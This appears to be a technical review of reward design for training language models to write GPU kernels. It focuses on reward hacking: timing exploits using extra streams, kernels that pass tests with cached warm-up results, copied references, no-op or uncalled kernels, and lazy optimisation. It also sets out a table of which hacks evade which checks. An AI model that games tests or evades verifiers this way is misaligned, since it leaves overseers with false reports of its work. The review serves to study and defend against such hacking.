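CUDA-L1 uses scores both as rewards for updating the model and as information in its prompts, and even a well-placed clip would affect only the rewards. Li and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning worked poorly on this task, and they attributed this to the model never seeing the rewards it earns. Their remedy, contrastive reinforcement learning, puts earlier kernels and their scores into the prompt. The model has to explain which ones were fastest and why, describe a better approach, and then write a new kernel. If the new kernel succeeds, it joins the collection used for later prompts.

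Each prompt contains two earlier kernels. To choose them, the system groups the stored kernels into buckets by score and draws two different buckets, favouring the higher-scoring ones. With s̄_i for the average score in bucket i, μ_s for the mean of these averages and τ for a temperature setting, the probability of drawing bucket i is

P(B_i) = exp((s̄_i − μ_s)/τ) / Σ_j exp((s̄_j − μ_s)/τ)

The system then picks one kernel at random from each chosen bucket. Li and colleagues wanted examples that were both fast and different enough from each other to make a comparison useful.

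Subtracting μ_s doesn't change the selection probabilities, because the factor exp(−μ_s/τ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator and cancels. CUDA-L1 says the subtraction keeps large scores from dominating the selection, but it can't have that effect. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, divided by τ. At τ = 1, a bucket of exploits at 18x is exp(16), or about 9 million, times as likely to be drawn first as a bucket of legitimate kernels at 2x. A higher temperature greatly reduces this ratio, but even at τ = 10 the exploits are about five times as likely to be drawn first.

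These scores appear to be the unclipped ones. Li and colleagues say they use the measured speedup both to update the model and to build prompts, and they present smoothing as a change to the GRPO step. The sample prompt in their blog post also labels its kernels with plain speedups of 1.2x, 2.8x and 1.5x. If the selection used the clipped values instead, scores could differ by at most 3, so at τ = 1 the best bucket would be at most about 20 times as likely to be chosen as the worst.

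An undetected exploit can therefore spread even if its advantage does nothing to reinforce it. It enters the collection with a very high score and appears in later prompts as an example to beat, where the model has to explain what makes it so fast. A good explanation of the stream exploit would describe how to reproduce it. The published prompt forbids storing results and changing the task's dimensions, but it has no rule about streams, which are a normal tool in legitimate GPU code. The two examples in a prompt come from different buckets, but both could still be exploits, for example one at 17x and one at 18x.

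Kevin's training can also show the model an exploit it has just written, but only within the same four-turn trajectory, whereas CUDA-L1's collection lasts throughout training. To clear an exploit from that collection, someone would have to fix the timing code and also remeasure or delete the stored kernels, because their old scores would otherwise keep getting them selected for the prompt.

The two routes reinforce each other. If the examples lead more of a group to use the exploit, fewer kernels without it remain for comparison, and the exploit's share of recent rewards rises towards the level at which the clip stops working. Clipping the selection scores as well would be simple and would lose little, because a kernel can be a useful example without being nine million times as likely to be selected as another.

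### From 17.7x to 3.12x

Li and colleagues first reported a mean speedup of 17.7x over the 250 KernelBench tasks and a maximum of 449x, in an abstract that their Hugging Face page still displays. In the revised paper, they report a mean of 3.12x and a maximum of 120x. The abstract of their ICLR 2026 poster also gives the mean as 3.12x and specifies that this is "against default baselines".

A reader of the earlier results wrote on the Hugging Face page that several people had tested the kernels independently and found severe benchmarking errors in every problem they looked at. These included timing that ignored work on extra streams, and kernels that passed the correctness test using results stored during the warm-up, although their later outputs were wrong. The reader retested five randomly chosen problems and found speedups below 1.5x on all five after correcting the timing and removing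 optimisations that PyTorch already offers. Five problems are a small sample, but these speedups are far below 17.7x. The team replied that it had fixed the timing synchronisation and added comparisons with stronger baselines.

The reply doesn't give the share of the drop that came from the timing fix, but the fix probably accounts for most of it. Li and colleagues attribute an artificial overall speedup of 18x to the stream exploit, which is almost exactly the first headline figure. If 168 kernels without the exploit averaged 3.12x and the mean over all 250 was 17.7x, the other 82 would have had to average about 48x, which is plausible in a set with a maximum of 449x. A typical kernel with the exploit may therefore have measured well over 18x, because the 18x average includes the kernels without it.

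Stronger baselines are a less likely explanation, because the 3.12x speedup is still relative to ordinary PyTorch. The revised results also still include kernels that rely on CUDA Graphs, a feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them with less overhead. In one example, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), the speedup was 3.4x, and none of the other optimisations helped without CUDA Graphs.

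If the stream exploit caused the high speedups in the first results, those results also show that measuring on a second GPU does little to expose it. The same kernels had reported mean speedups of 17.8x on the H100, 19.0x on the RTX 3090 and 16.5x on the L40, all within 10% of the 17.7x on the A100. The means on two other GPU models were somewhat lower, at 14.7x and 13.9x. These are averages, not repeat measurements of single kernels, but an inflated score that carries over to different GPU models would probably also appear on a second GPU of the same model.

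The corrected results are still good, though the mean overstates the typical speedup. The median is 1.42x, and 226 of the 250 kernels beat the reference by more than 1%. When Li and colleagues had Claude 4 add CUDA Graphs to the references, the median fell to 1.20x and a quarter of the kernels were at 0.954x or below, slower than the reference. Against torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser, the median was 1.72x. This is higher than against plain PyTorch, which suggests that compiling made many of the references slower. These figures all come from the 250 tasks that supplied the examples for the first training stage, so they are not comparable with Kevin's results on unseen tasks.

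The new maximum of 120x raises a different problem, because the correct output for that task is all zeros whatever the input. The reference computes a 3D convolution and a normalisation, replaces every positive value with zero, and then replaces every negative value with zero. CUDA-L1's solution, which Li and colleagues present as a mathematical short-circuit, detects this case and returns zeros prepared in advance, without doing the convolution.

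This kernel gives the right answer for every input, so it would pass any number of correctness tests, and it would be just as fast on a second GPU. But the task's designers presumably meant to test a convolution, so the fault is in the task, and the remedy is to repair or remove it. Until then, the reward for such a kernel depends entirely on how the reward function treats very large speedups. The kernel also raises the average speedup, contributing 0.48 to the mean of 3.12x. The other 249 tasks average 2.65x.

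## AutoTriton, TritonRL and a fine-tuned GPT-5: hacking that does not depend on speed

Caps and clips limit the reward an exploit can gain from a large reported speedup. *AutoTriton* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different team from CUDA-L1's) left speed out of the reward. Its model still learned to cheat, because passing the correctness gate earned a reward by itself.

AutoTriton is an 8-billion-parameter model that writes kernels in Triton, a Python-based language that takes care of many details CUDA leaves to the programmer. It first learned from 14,102 worked examples and then trained on 6,302 tasks, using GRPO with standardised advantages. With c as before and t = 1 for an answer that a rule-based check accepts as Triton code, the reward is

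R = c · t

A correct kernel earns 1 whether it runs at a tenth of PyTorch's speed or ten times PyTorch's speed. The reward includes the factor t because plain PyTorch code also passes the tests. To measure its effect, Li and colleagues counted the answers that lacked @triton.jit, a marker every Triton kernel needs.

| Training | KernelBench, single operations (100 tasks) | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) |
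|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 66 |
| Worked examples only | 4 | 4 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning without the rule | 25 | 18 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning with the rule | 6 | 5 |

The second and third rows are the clearest evidence that a correctness reward can encourage hacking. The model had almost stopped submitting plain PyTorch before reinforcement learning began. Training that rewarded only passing tests, not speed, brought the behavior back.

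The rule only requires a Triton kernel to be present, and the model often satisfied it by writing a kernel for a ReLU and leaving the convolution before it to PyTorch, as Kevin did. Sometimes it wrote a kernel and never called it. When Liu and colleagues tested the released model, about 10% of its answers to KernelBench's single-operation tasks were still hacks.

### When cheating beats trying

An honest kernel that passes earns exactly as much as a hack under this reward, so a hack can't push its advantage below zero, as it can with raw speedups. The trouble is that honest attempts often fail. If an honest attempt passes with probability q, its average reward is q. If the harness catches a share d of hacks and the rest pass, a hack earns 1 − d on average. Cheating therefore pays whenever

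d < 1 − q

Harder tasks need a better hack detector, however the reward treats speed. Before reinforcement learning, 29% of AutoTriton's answers to the single-operation tasks were correct. Some of those may have been hacks, so q was at most 0.29, and the harness had to catch at least 71% of hacks for honest work to have the higher expected reward. On KernelBench's full networks, only 6% of answers were correct, so the harness had to catch at least 94% of hacks.

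Li and colleagues suggest rewarding shorter running times as a possible remedy. That could encourage copying the reference on tasks where genuine kernels are slower than it. AutoTriton's median speedup on single operations was 0.69x even with ten attempts per task. Kevin's formula would give a correct kernel at that speed a reward of 0.99, compared with 1.3 for a copy of the reference.

Reinforcement learning may not be the only source of this behaviour. Some of AutoTriton's worked examples came from torch.compile, which often generates Triton code for simple operations and calls a library for the heavy ones. KernelLLM, another 8-billion-parameter model, was trained on similar compiler output without any reward, and it also leaves the main computation to PyTorch. But AutoTriton also tested reinforcement learning without the worked examples, and most of the resulting answers were hacks, so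 the reward can produce the behaviour on its own.

### TritonRL's verifier

Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TritonRL*, tried to close the gate to these hacks. They started from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned it on kernels written by a larger model, and then used reinforcement learning. An answer has to get through several checks:

1. A rule looks for a Triton kernel.
2. A second set of rules checks that the code calls the kernel and doesn't hand the work to PyTorch modules.
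3. A language model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, judges whether the kernel does the intended work. Its prompt rules out kernels that copy their input, skip a necessary step or leave any core computation to PyTorch.
4. The harness runs KernelBench's usual correctness test.

With v = 1 for an answer that gets through the first three checks, the two rewards are

R_correct = v · c

R_speedup = v · c · min(s, 2)

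The verifier greatly affects the scores of finished models. The table gives the percentage of KernelBench tasks for which at least one of ten answers was correct, with and without the checks for hacking. The two TritonRL models learned from different teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

| Model | Single operations: without checks | With checks | Fused operations: without checks | With checks |
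|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 examples only | 60 | 54 | 67 | 13 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS examples only | 73 | 64 | 25 | 13 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 78 | 76 | 30 | 23 |

Woo and colleagues conclude from the small gap on single operations that their verifier prevents hacking. The results on fused tasks support this much less well. For the model taught by DeepSeek-R1, the gap on these tasks was 54 points both before and after reinforcement learning. The model taught by GPT-OSS had a gap of only 12 points before reinforcement learning, so the choice of teacher mattered more than the verifier. Reinforcement learning used only single-operation tasks, which may be why it did so little for fused ones. Woo and colleagues also have no training run without the verifier for comparison, whereas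 Liu and colleagues did train a model with their own hacking check switched off.

AutoTriton's fall from 94% to 1% also depends on a strict definition of cheating. Liu and colleagues report that the same model matched or beat PyTorch on 30.6% of the fused tasks and reached a speedup of at least 1.2x on 9.2%. They don't count lazy optimisation as hacking, but TritonRL's judge rejects it. The strict rule stops a model from earning the correctness reward with a trivial ReLU kernel. It also gives no reward to a kernel that sensibly leaves a matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's tuned library and runs faster by fusing the rest.

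### Separate rewards for the plan and the code

TritonRL's answers consist of a long piece of reasoning, which the paper calls the plan, followed by code. Speed enters only through the plan. Its tokens (the units of text a model generates) get an advantage based on R_speedup, while the code tokens get one based on R_correct. The idea is that code which faithfully carries out a slow plan shouldn't take the blame for the plan. Both advantages subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and the training objective combines the two parts as

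J = α · J_plan + J_code, with α = 0.1

The small α partly makes up for length, since the plan accounts for about 90% of the tokens.

This leaves little extra reward for a large reported speedup. Suppose one answer in a group of 16 gets past every check and the others fail. Each code token in that answer has an advantage of 0.94 at any speed. Each plan token has a weighted advantage of 0.09 if the reported speedup is 1x, and 0.19 if it is 2x or more. Summed over the whole answer, the advantage of an exploit at 200x is only about 1.5 times that of a copied reference at 1x, so the copy still gets most of what the exploit gets.

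Woo and colleagues compared the split with a single reward for every token, β · R_correct + (1 − β) · R_speedup. They also tried all four ways of assigning the two rewards to plan and code. The figures are again percentages of single-operation tasks with at least one success in ten attempts.

| Reward | Correct | Faster than PyTorch | More than twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for the plan, correctness for the code | 78 | 36 | 13 |
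| Speed for both | 78 | 33 | 13 |
| Correctness for the plan, speed for the code | 77 | 35 | 12 |
| Correctness for both | 69 | 31 | 12 |
| Single reward, speed only (β = 0) | 65 | 33 | 15 |
| Single reward, β = 0.9 | 75 | 31 | 11 |
| Single reward, correctness only (β = 1) | 70 | 35 | 12 |

Each point is one task and each row is one training run, so differences of two or three points mean little. Among the single rewards, the speed-only reward produced 33 kernels faster than PyTorch, compared with 35 for the correctness-only reward. Setting α to 0, which removes speed from the split reward, lowered correctness from 78% to 72% and the share faster than PyTorch from 36% to 32%.

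The verifier's rejections lower the share of fused tasks with at least one valid answer, so that share is a rough measure of hacking. It was 63% with the chosen split, 54% with the two rewards swapped, and 39% when either reward was used for both parts. If this holds up in repeat runs, using both rewards seems to matter more than which part gets which, because using the speed reward for both parts, including the plan, did as badly as using no speed reward. The paper instead takes the results as a sign that the speed reward belongs on the plan.

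### How far to trust the judge

Liu and colleagues object that TritonRL relies on an "imprecise" language-model judge when it could check what the code does as it runs. In the final version of their paper, Woo and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence on accuracy:

- They gave the judge's prompt to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and compared its verdicts with those of the full verifier on 4,000 kernels for single-operation tasks. The false positive and false negative rates were both 2%.
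- On 22 kernels that had passed the tests, the rates against human experts were 5% and 9%.
- They rescored the finished models with Opus 4.5 as the judge. The TritonRL models' correctness changed by at most one point, and AutoTriton's fell from 57% to 54%.

The rescoring is the most useful check, because it shows that the model hadn't just learned to fool one judge. The other two are weaker evidence. The 4,000 kernels include failures and obvious violations that need no judge, and both models used the same definition of cheating. The human rates match one and two errors among all 22 kernels, and in a sample that small, two errors would be compatible with a true error rate above 25%. This match also suggests that the percentages are shares of all kernels judged. If so, and if a tenth of the kernels are hacks, a verifier that wrongly passes 2% of all kernels misses a fifth of the hacks.

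A verifier that misses a fifth of hacks would be tolerable on single operations. After learning from DeepSeek-R1's examples, the model succeeded on 31% of those tasks in one attempt, so by the earlier inequality the verifier needs to catch 69% of hacks. On fused tasks the model succeeded on 4%, so the verifier would need to catch 96%. The accuracy checks cover only single operations, where the requirement is easier to meet.

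### Six hacks from a fine-tuned GPT-5

In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, a study by the company Makora, the reward for a kernel with speedup s is

R = c / (1 + e^(−(s − 0.8)))

Here s measures the kernel's speed against torch.compile rather than ordinary PyTorch. The reward rises smoothly towards 1, which acts as a soft cap. A correct kernel earns 0.43 at half the baseline's speed, 0.55 at the same speed, 0.77 at twice the speed and 0.90 at three times. An exploit with an 18x speedup earns just under 1, less than twice the reward for matching the baseline.

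Most of the reward is thus for correctness, which improved much more than speed. The share of kernels that were correct in one attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, while the geometric mean speedup rose only from 0.73x to 0.81x. Makora attributes the small gain in speed partly to the weak incentive for it and partly to the extra tasks solved, which included harder ones with less room for speedup.

Makora lists six kinds of hack and uses two defences. The first traces the functions and classes that the answer's main class refers to, directly or indirectly, and gives a reward of 0 if they include no custom kernel. The second is a GPT-5 judge, whose prompt contains a list of known hacks and a label for unknown ones. The table applies three automatic checks to Makora's descriptions of the hacks, assuming the answer contains no other custom kernel. The last column shows the kind of check Liu and colleagues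 use, which records whether any Triton kernel runs.

| Hack | What the code does | Search for @triton.jit | Trace of references | Record of kernels run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch operation | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch that never runs | Missed | Missed | Caught |
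| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| No-op kernel | Adds zero or multiplies by one | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Even a record of what ran does not catch the last three, because each of them does run a custom kernel. Catching them requires some judgement about what the kernel contributes, which is a point in favour of TritonRL's judge, although it is imprecise.

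All six can have a measured speedup near 1x because PyTorch still does the real work, though the pointless kernels in the last three make the code slightly slower. Code with a forgotten kernel can show a large speedup only if it also skips the computation, as in the example from Liu and colleagues. A cap does not affect a hack at 1x, and with a logarithm the hack still earns the reward for correctness, as with Kevin's copied references. Makora's curve gives such a hack a reward of about 0.55, or 0.5 if plain PyTorch runs at 0.8 times the speed of torch.compile.

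Makora publishes no counts for any of the six hacks and no error rates for its judge. The judge is also the model that Makora's fine-tuning starts from, so the judge and the fine-tuned model may share blind spots. Rescoring with an unrelated model, as TritonRL did, would help to show whether they do.

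## Dr. Kernel: a cap at three times the reference speed

TritonRL's cap of 2 had little effect because most of the training signal came from correctness. In Dr. Kernel, speed can supply three quarters of the reward, so the project is a better test of what a cap achieves. Liu and colleagues presented it at the machine learning conference ICML 2026. They trained two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, to write Triton kernels and improve them over three turns. Both models first learned from 8,000 conversations in which GPT-5 worked on a kernel for five turns, then had 300 steps of reinforcement learning.

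The reward for each turn is

R = c + c · min(s, 3)

A wrong kernel earns 0. A correct one earns 1 plus its speedup over PyTorch, with the speedup capped at 3, so it earns 1.5 at half of PyTorch's speed, 2 at the same speed, and 4 at three times the speed or more. Kevin's formula is the same except that its correctness bonus is 0.3 and it has no cap. An exploit with a reported speedup of 18x earns 4 instead of the 19 it would earn without the cap.

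Liu and colleagues cap the reward because timing errors occasionally make an ordinary kernel look many times faster than it is, and without a cap these errors could produce huge rewards. They also observe that language models rarely achieve real speedups above 3x, so the cap should rarely reduce the reward for a genuine improvement.

Dr. Kernel's results for GPT-5, which never trained on this reward, support the second reason on fused operations. Only 3.0% of GPT-5's answers to those tasks ran at 2x or faster, so at most 3.0% can have reached 3x. On single operations, 11.0% ran at 2x or faster, and the cap may matter more there. CUDA-L1's one-line solution for the diagonal matrix, at 64x, would get the same maximum reward as a kernel at 3x. The cap therefore doesn't discourage such a solution, but once a model has reached 3x, the reward doesn't encourage finding one either. Stronger models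 would presumably need a higher cap.

Neither reason for the cap has much to do with cheating. A model can learn to produce an exploit, because it works every time, but not a timing artefact, which occurs at random. The cap keeps the reward for either at or below 4, but it doesn't limit how often the model submits the exploit.

### How hard one exploit can pull

Like Kevin's training, Dr. Kernel's gives each turn credit for the turns after it, but without a discount:

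G_t = R_t + R_{t+1} + … up to the third turn

An exploit in the third turn therefore adds its whole reward to the returns for the first two, but the cap limits how much it can add. A broken kernel followed by an exploit and then a failure gives the first turn a return of at most 4, compared with 9 for an honest 2x kernel in all three turns. In Kevin's formula, which has no cap, the same comparison favoured an 18x exploit by about two to one. Two exploits after a broken kernel can raise the first turn's return to 8, which is still less than the 9 for honest 2x kernels but more than the 6.6 for honest 1.2x kernels.

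Passing no credit back would avoid the problem, but when Liu and colleagues tried this by setting the discount factor to zero, so that each turn kept only its own reward, performance on the first turn fell substantially. The first kernel no longer received any credit for being a good starting point.

For each task the model produces 16 trajectories, and training compares each turn with the same turn in the other trajectories. With N for the number of trajectories that have a valid answer at that turn, the leave-one-out advantage is

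A_i = G_i − (1/(N − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} G_j

Ordinary GRPO includes an answer's own return in the average used as its baseline. Liu and colleagues object that the baseline then depends on the answer it is used to evaluate. One Nth of each return cancels out, which multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/N. If N were constant, this would act like a slightly lower learning rate, but N can fall in later turns, when some trajectories have run out of room or stopped early, so the factor varies from turn to turn. Leaving the answer out of its own baseline removes this factor. It also reinforces rare successes more strongly, as Liu and colleagues point out, and it does the same for rare exploits.

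Dr. Kernel does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so the cap limits them directly. If everything else in the group fails, a third-turn exploit's advantage equals its reward, which is at most 4. A kernel at PyTorch's speed in its place would have an advantage of 2. With standardised advantages, both would get 3.87 and the cap would make no difference.

The cap also protects the other answers in the group. When an exploit replaces a failure, the baseline for each of the other fifteen answers rises by the exploit's reward divided by 15. That is 0.27 at the cap, compared with 13.4 for an uncapped exploit at 200x. An honest kernel at 1.2x earns 2.2, so a single capped exploit can't make its advantage negative if the rest of the group are failures. Nine capped exploits can, because they raise the baseline by 9 × 4/15, or 2.4. The cap therefore works well while exploits are rare,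 but it stops protecting honest kernels once exploits make up most of the group.

A comparison run with GRPO levelled off after roughly 200 steps and did worse than the leave-one-out method in every turn. This gap is surprisingly large, because the paper's two formulas differ only by a factor of 16/15 for a full group. Smaller groups in later turns might explain part of it, and so might chance if each curve comes from a single run. The GRPO run may also have included the usual division by the standard deviation, which the paper's GRPO formula leaves out. In that case, the comparison would support letting the capped reward set the advantage.

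### Training without the hacking check

KernelGYM, the harness for this training, checks for hacking by recording which Triton kernels run in PyTorch's training and evaluation modes. It marks as incorrect any answer that "executes no Triton kernel in either mode", which catches answers that define a kernel but never call it. The wording doesn't make clear whether a kernel must run in both modes or only one. If one is enough, an answer could call its kernel in evaluation mode, skip the work in training mode, where the harness takes its measurements, and still pass.

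Liu and colleagues then trained a model with this check switched off and all other settings unchanged. The cap apparently still applied, since it is part of the reward formula, so this run is the most direct evidence of how a capped reward performs without a check for hacks.

The model was Qwen3-8B-Base, first trained on GPT-5's conversations. It then trained on 16 trajectories per task, with up to three turns each. During training, Liu and colleagues tested it on KernelBench's Level 2, the tasks with fused operations. They sampled eight answers per task and counted those that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. They used the check in every test, even when they had trained the model without it, so a hack always counted as a failure.

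With the check on during training, the share of good answers kept rising. Without it, the share levelled off after about 50 steps.

The formula helps explain this result. Before reinforcement learning, only 8.8% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to these tasks were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, so more than 90% of honest answers would have earned less than 2. A hack that leaves the computation to PyTorch runs at about 1x and earns about 2 almost every time, and one that skips the computation can earn up to 4. A lower cap would not have helped against the first hack, or against Kevin's copied references, unless it removed all reward for beating PyTorch.

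The experiment shows that a cap at 3 was not enough to keep training from stalling without a check for hacks. To show that the cap was useless, Liu and colleagues would have needed a run with neither the check nor the cap, which might have stalled sooner or collapsed. They also report no run with the check but without the cap, so we don't know whether the cap adds anything once the check catches the common hacks. They don't give a hacking rate for the unchecked run either. Because the test counts hacks as failures, that run's flat curve could mean that hacks were replacing genuine kernels or that genuine kernels had stopped improving. The first is more likely, because only the check differed between the runs.

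The paper's hacking rates come from a different model, the 14-billion-parameter one, which was trained with the check on. On the fused tasks, the share of its answers that were hacks fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. On single operations the share was 1.7%, compared with about 10% for AutoTriton. The starting rate gives a rough idea of how common hacks were in the unchecked run. If a fifth of answers are hacks and they are spread evenly over the tasks, 97% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one.

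The fall to 3% is good evidence that a model abandons a hack that earns no reward, but weaker evidence that the model has stopped cheating. The rate appears to count only the hacks that KernelGYM's check detects, and those are the ones that training penalised. A model that had switched to calling a pointless kernel, as in three of the six hacks on Makora's list, would have shown the same improvement. A second check that misses different hacks, such as the language-model judge that Woo and colleagues used to rescore their finished models, could settle this.

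### Half the reward for matching PyTorch

A copy of the reference, at 1.0x, earns 2 out of a possible 4 under this formula. KernelGYM's check stops a plain copy because no Triton kernel runs. But the model can pass the check and still earn the 2 by writing a kernel for some trivial part of the task. This is lazy optimisation, which also occurred in Kevin's training.

It showed up in training when the share of answers at least as fast as PyTorch rose steadily but the share at 1.2x or faster stopped rising after about 100 steps. In one example, the model wrote a kernel for a sum over channels and left everything else to PyTorch. That kernel took up 0.014% of the answer's GPU time, so even an infinitely fast version would have made no noticeable difference.

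The cap probably isn't responsible, even though it limits the reward for ambitious answers. Suppose a model can choose between a lazy answer at 1x and an ambitious one that is faster but fails more often. The table shows how often the ambitious answer must pass, as a percentage of the lazy answer's pass rate, to earn the same average reward.

| Speedup of the ambitious answer | Dr. Kernel: 1 + min(s, 3) | Kevin: 0.3 + s |
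|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 91% | 87% |
| 1.5x | 80% | 72% |
| 2x | 67% | 57% |
| 3x | 50% | 39% |
| 5x | 50% | 25% |

The cap affects only the last row. At 1.2x, which is about the speedup these models can realistically achieve, attempting an optimization lowers the expected reward under either formula unless the optimized kernel is almost as likely to be correct as an unoptimized one. The larger correctness bonus makes this requirement somewhat stricter. Baronio and colleagues had found that a bonus of 1 led smaller models related to Kevin to neglect speed, and Liu and colleagues report no test of a smaller bonus.

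The difficulty of the tasks contributes too. A convolution often takes up most of the running time in a fused task, and PyTorch runs convolutions with cuDNN, NVIDIA's highly tuned library. Liu and colleagues saw their model attempt convolutions in Triton during training without matching cuDNN. Even their example of a good solution leaves the convolution unchanged and fuses the operations around it.

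### Paying for the share of GPU time

Liu and colleagues first suspected that unstable training was keeping the model from producing more of the faster kernels. In large-scale reinforcement learning, one program generates the answers and another computes the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The researchers therefore discarded every answer whose average ratio between these probabilities fell outside 0.999 to 1.001. Training became much steadier, but the share of kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2x still stopped rising at the same level.

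They then changed the reward. KernelGYM's profiler measures how much of the GPU time the generated kernels account for:

P = T_generated / T_total

and the new reward adds this share:

R = c + c · min(s, 3) + c · P

The lazy kernel for the channel sum gets almost no extra reward. An answer with better fusion, whose kernels took 86.15% of the GPU time, gets an extra 0.86. With that share, an ambitious answer at 1.2x has to pass only 65% as often as the lazy one to get the same average reward, down from 91% without the extra reward.

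A filter goes with the reward. Training keeps an answer with probability

p = clip((P − 0.3)/0.1, 0, 1)

so it drops everything with a share below 30%, keeps everything from 40% up, and keeps half of the answers at 35%. A lazy answer that passes the correctness test then no longer teaches the model anything.

Rewarding GPU time has an obvious danger, which is that a slower kernel takes more of it. Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup term dominates, since P can't exceed 1. The algebra bears them out for one kind of padding. Suppose the reference takes time T, and the answer spends time a in PyTorch's kernels and b in its own. Ignoring overheads, and below the cap,

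s + P = T/(a + b) + b/(a + b) = (T + b)/(a + b)

If the answer does some of PyTorch's work, a is smaller than T and a larger b always lowers the sum, so slowing down a useful kernel doesn't raise the reward. If PyTorch still does all the work, a equals T and the sum is 1 whatever b is. A lazy answer therefore gets a reward of 2 with or without a deliberately slow kernel.

The filter upsets this balance. A pointless kernel that runs for two thirds as long as PyTorch's part has a 40% share of the runtime and a speedup of 0.6x. Its reward is still 2, but the filter keeps it and would have dropped the same answer without the added runtime. A model could exploit this, although it would have to find the trick by chance, and Liu and colleagues describe no such case.

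The speedup also isn't the main influence on how much a model replaces. An answer that replaces everything has a share of 1 and earns 2 + s, so it beats a lazy answer at any speed. At half of PyTorch's speed, it earns 2.5. This may be a sensible way to get the model to attempt the most time-consuming operations at all, but it also rewards replacing a cuDNN convolution with a slower kernel.

The new terms do nothing against exploits that skip work. A generated kernel that computes only a tenth of the output and passes because of leftover memory still accounts for nearly all of the GPU time. Its reward therefore rises from 4 to almost 5, and the filter keeps it.

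The paper shows the separate effect of the profiling reward and the filter only as training curves. The reward and filter raised the share of kernels at 1.2x or faster well above the old ceiling and made training more stable. A version of the filter with a hard cut-off at 30% did worse than the gradual one but better than training without profiling terms. The numbers below are for the complete recipe, including its other parts. They give the percentage of answers to the fused tasks that were correct and reached each speed.

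| Model | 1x | 1.2x | 1.5x | 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model before reinforcement learning | 8.8 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Dr. Kernel, 8B | 46.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Dr. Kernel, 14B | 49.2 | 25.6 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 46.7 | 28.6 | 13.1 | 3.0 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of kernels at 1.2x or faster more than tripled. The share at 1x or faster grew by 37 percentage points, but only 14 of those came from kernels at 1.2x or above. The profiling terms seem to have reduced lazy optimisation but not eliminated it.

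The gains shrink further against a stronger baseline. When Liu and colleagues timed the answers against torch.compile, 1.9% of the larger model's answers reached a 1.2x speedup, down from 25.6% against ordinary PyTorch. GPT-5's share fell from 28.6% to 3.6%. PyTorch's own compiler could evidently do much of the fusion the models had learned.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-kernel*, built on this reward and got further. Their model's answers to the fused tasks matched or beat PyTorch's speed 70.6% of the time. Their formula also sums correctness, speedup and share of GPU time, but shows no cap, although they say that their training set-up follows Dr. Kernel's. The main addition is a library of optimisation techniques that the model extracts from its own successes and receives in later prompts. Such a library could spread an exploit, as could CUDA-L1's collection of earlier kernels.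 Fu and colleagues admit a technique only if the model again achieves a sufficient speedup with it, and they reject any technique that amounts to falling back on PyTorch. The repeat test, like CUDA-L1's second measurement, should filter out lucky timings but not exploits of the harness.

### The same cap on AMD chips

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reused Dr. Kernel's reward, including the speedup cap of 3, and its leave-one-out advantage to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct to write HIP kernels. The model wrote four candidates per task on AMD's MI350X chips. The lab added a second limit for abnormal timings, which clips any reward more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the last 100 rewards.

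This clip resembles CUDA-L1's, but here the reward is already capped, so a timing error can add only a few points and the clip has little left to remove. While most kernels fail, the clip may instead remove the reward for speed. The fine-tuned model got 13% of the fused tasks right before reinforcement learning. If the training tasks were about as hard, and a correct kernel earned about 2 as in Dr. Kernel, the mean reward would be 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.67. The clip would then limit rewards to about 1.27, so a correct kernel at PyTorch's speed, a legitimate one at 3x and an exploit at 200x would all earn the same. Once 60% of kernels are correct, the limit rises to about 2.67, and speedups up to 1.67x count in full.

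Correctness on the fused tasks rose to 60%, but speed barely improved. About 60% of the correct kernels for these tasks matched PyTorch's speed, and none was much faster. The kernels mostly fused operations that take little compute, such as activations, and left the convolution to PyTorch, as the model had already learned to do from its worked examples. More ambitious answers tended to fail. In one, the fine-tuned model tried to write separate kernels for a transposed convolution, a normalisation, a pooling step and an activation, but never finished the code to call them. According to the lab, reinforcement learning taught the model which changes were safe rather than new ways to optimise. This is another case of lazy optimisation, and the reward here lacked Dr. Kernel's profiling terms.

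The lab describes its precautions against hacking but doesn't report how often hacking occurred. The pipeline that produced the worked examples tests each kernel on several sets of random inputs and rejects known shortcuts. The lab also built an audit that feeds correct, broken and deliberately deceptive kernels to its verifiers and counts their mistakes, but the post gives no results from it. None of the finished kernels had a large speedup, so there were probably few exploits with inflated speedups for the cap to limit. The lab plans to use a reward based on AMD's profiler next.

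## CUDA Agent: a few reward levels in place of the speedup ratio

Dr. Kernel's reward rises with speed until it reaches the cap. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the speedup ratio with four possible scores and gives every answer one of them. ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained the model from Seed1.6, ByteDance's 230-billion-parameter model. It works as an agent that writes a kernel, compiles it, times it and revises it over as many as 150 turns, and it receives the reward at the end.

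The harness compares the kernel with two baselines: ordinary PyTorch, or eager mode, which runs one operation after another, and torch.compile.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails the correctness test | −1 |
| Correct, but not more than 5% faster than eager mode | 1 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than eager mode, but not torch.compile | 2 |
| Correct and more than 5% faster than both | 3 |

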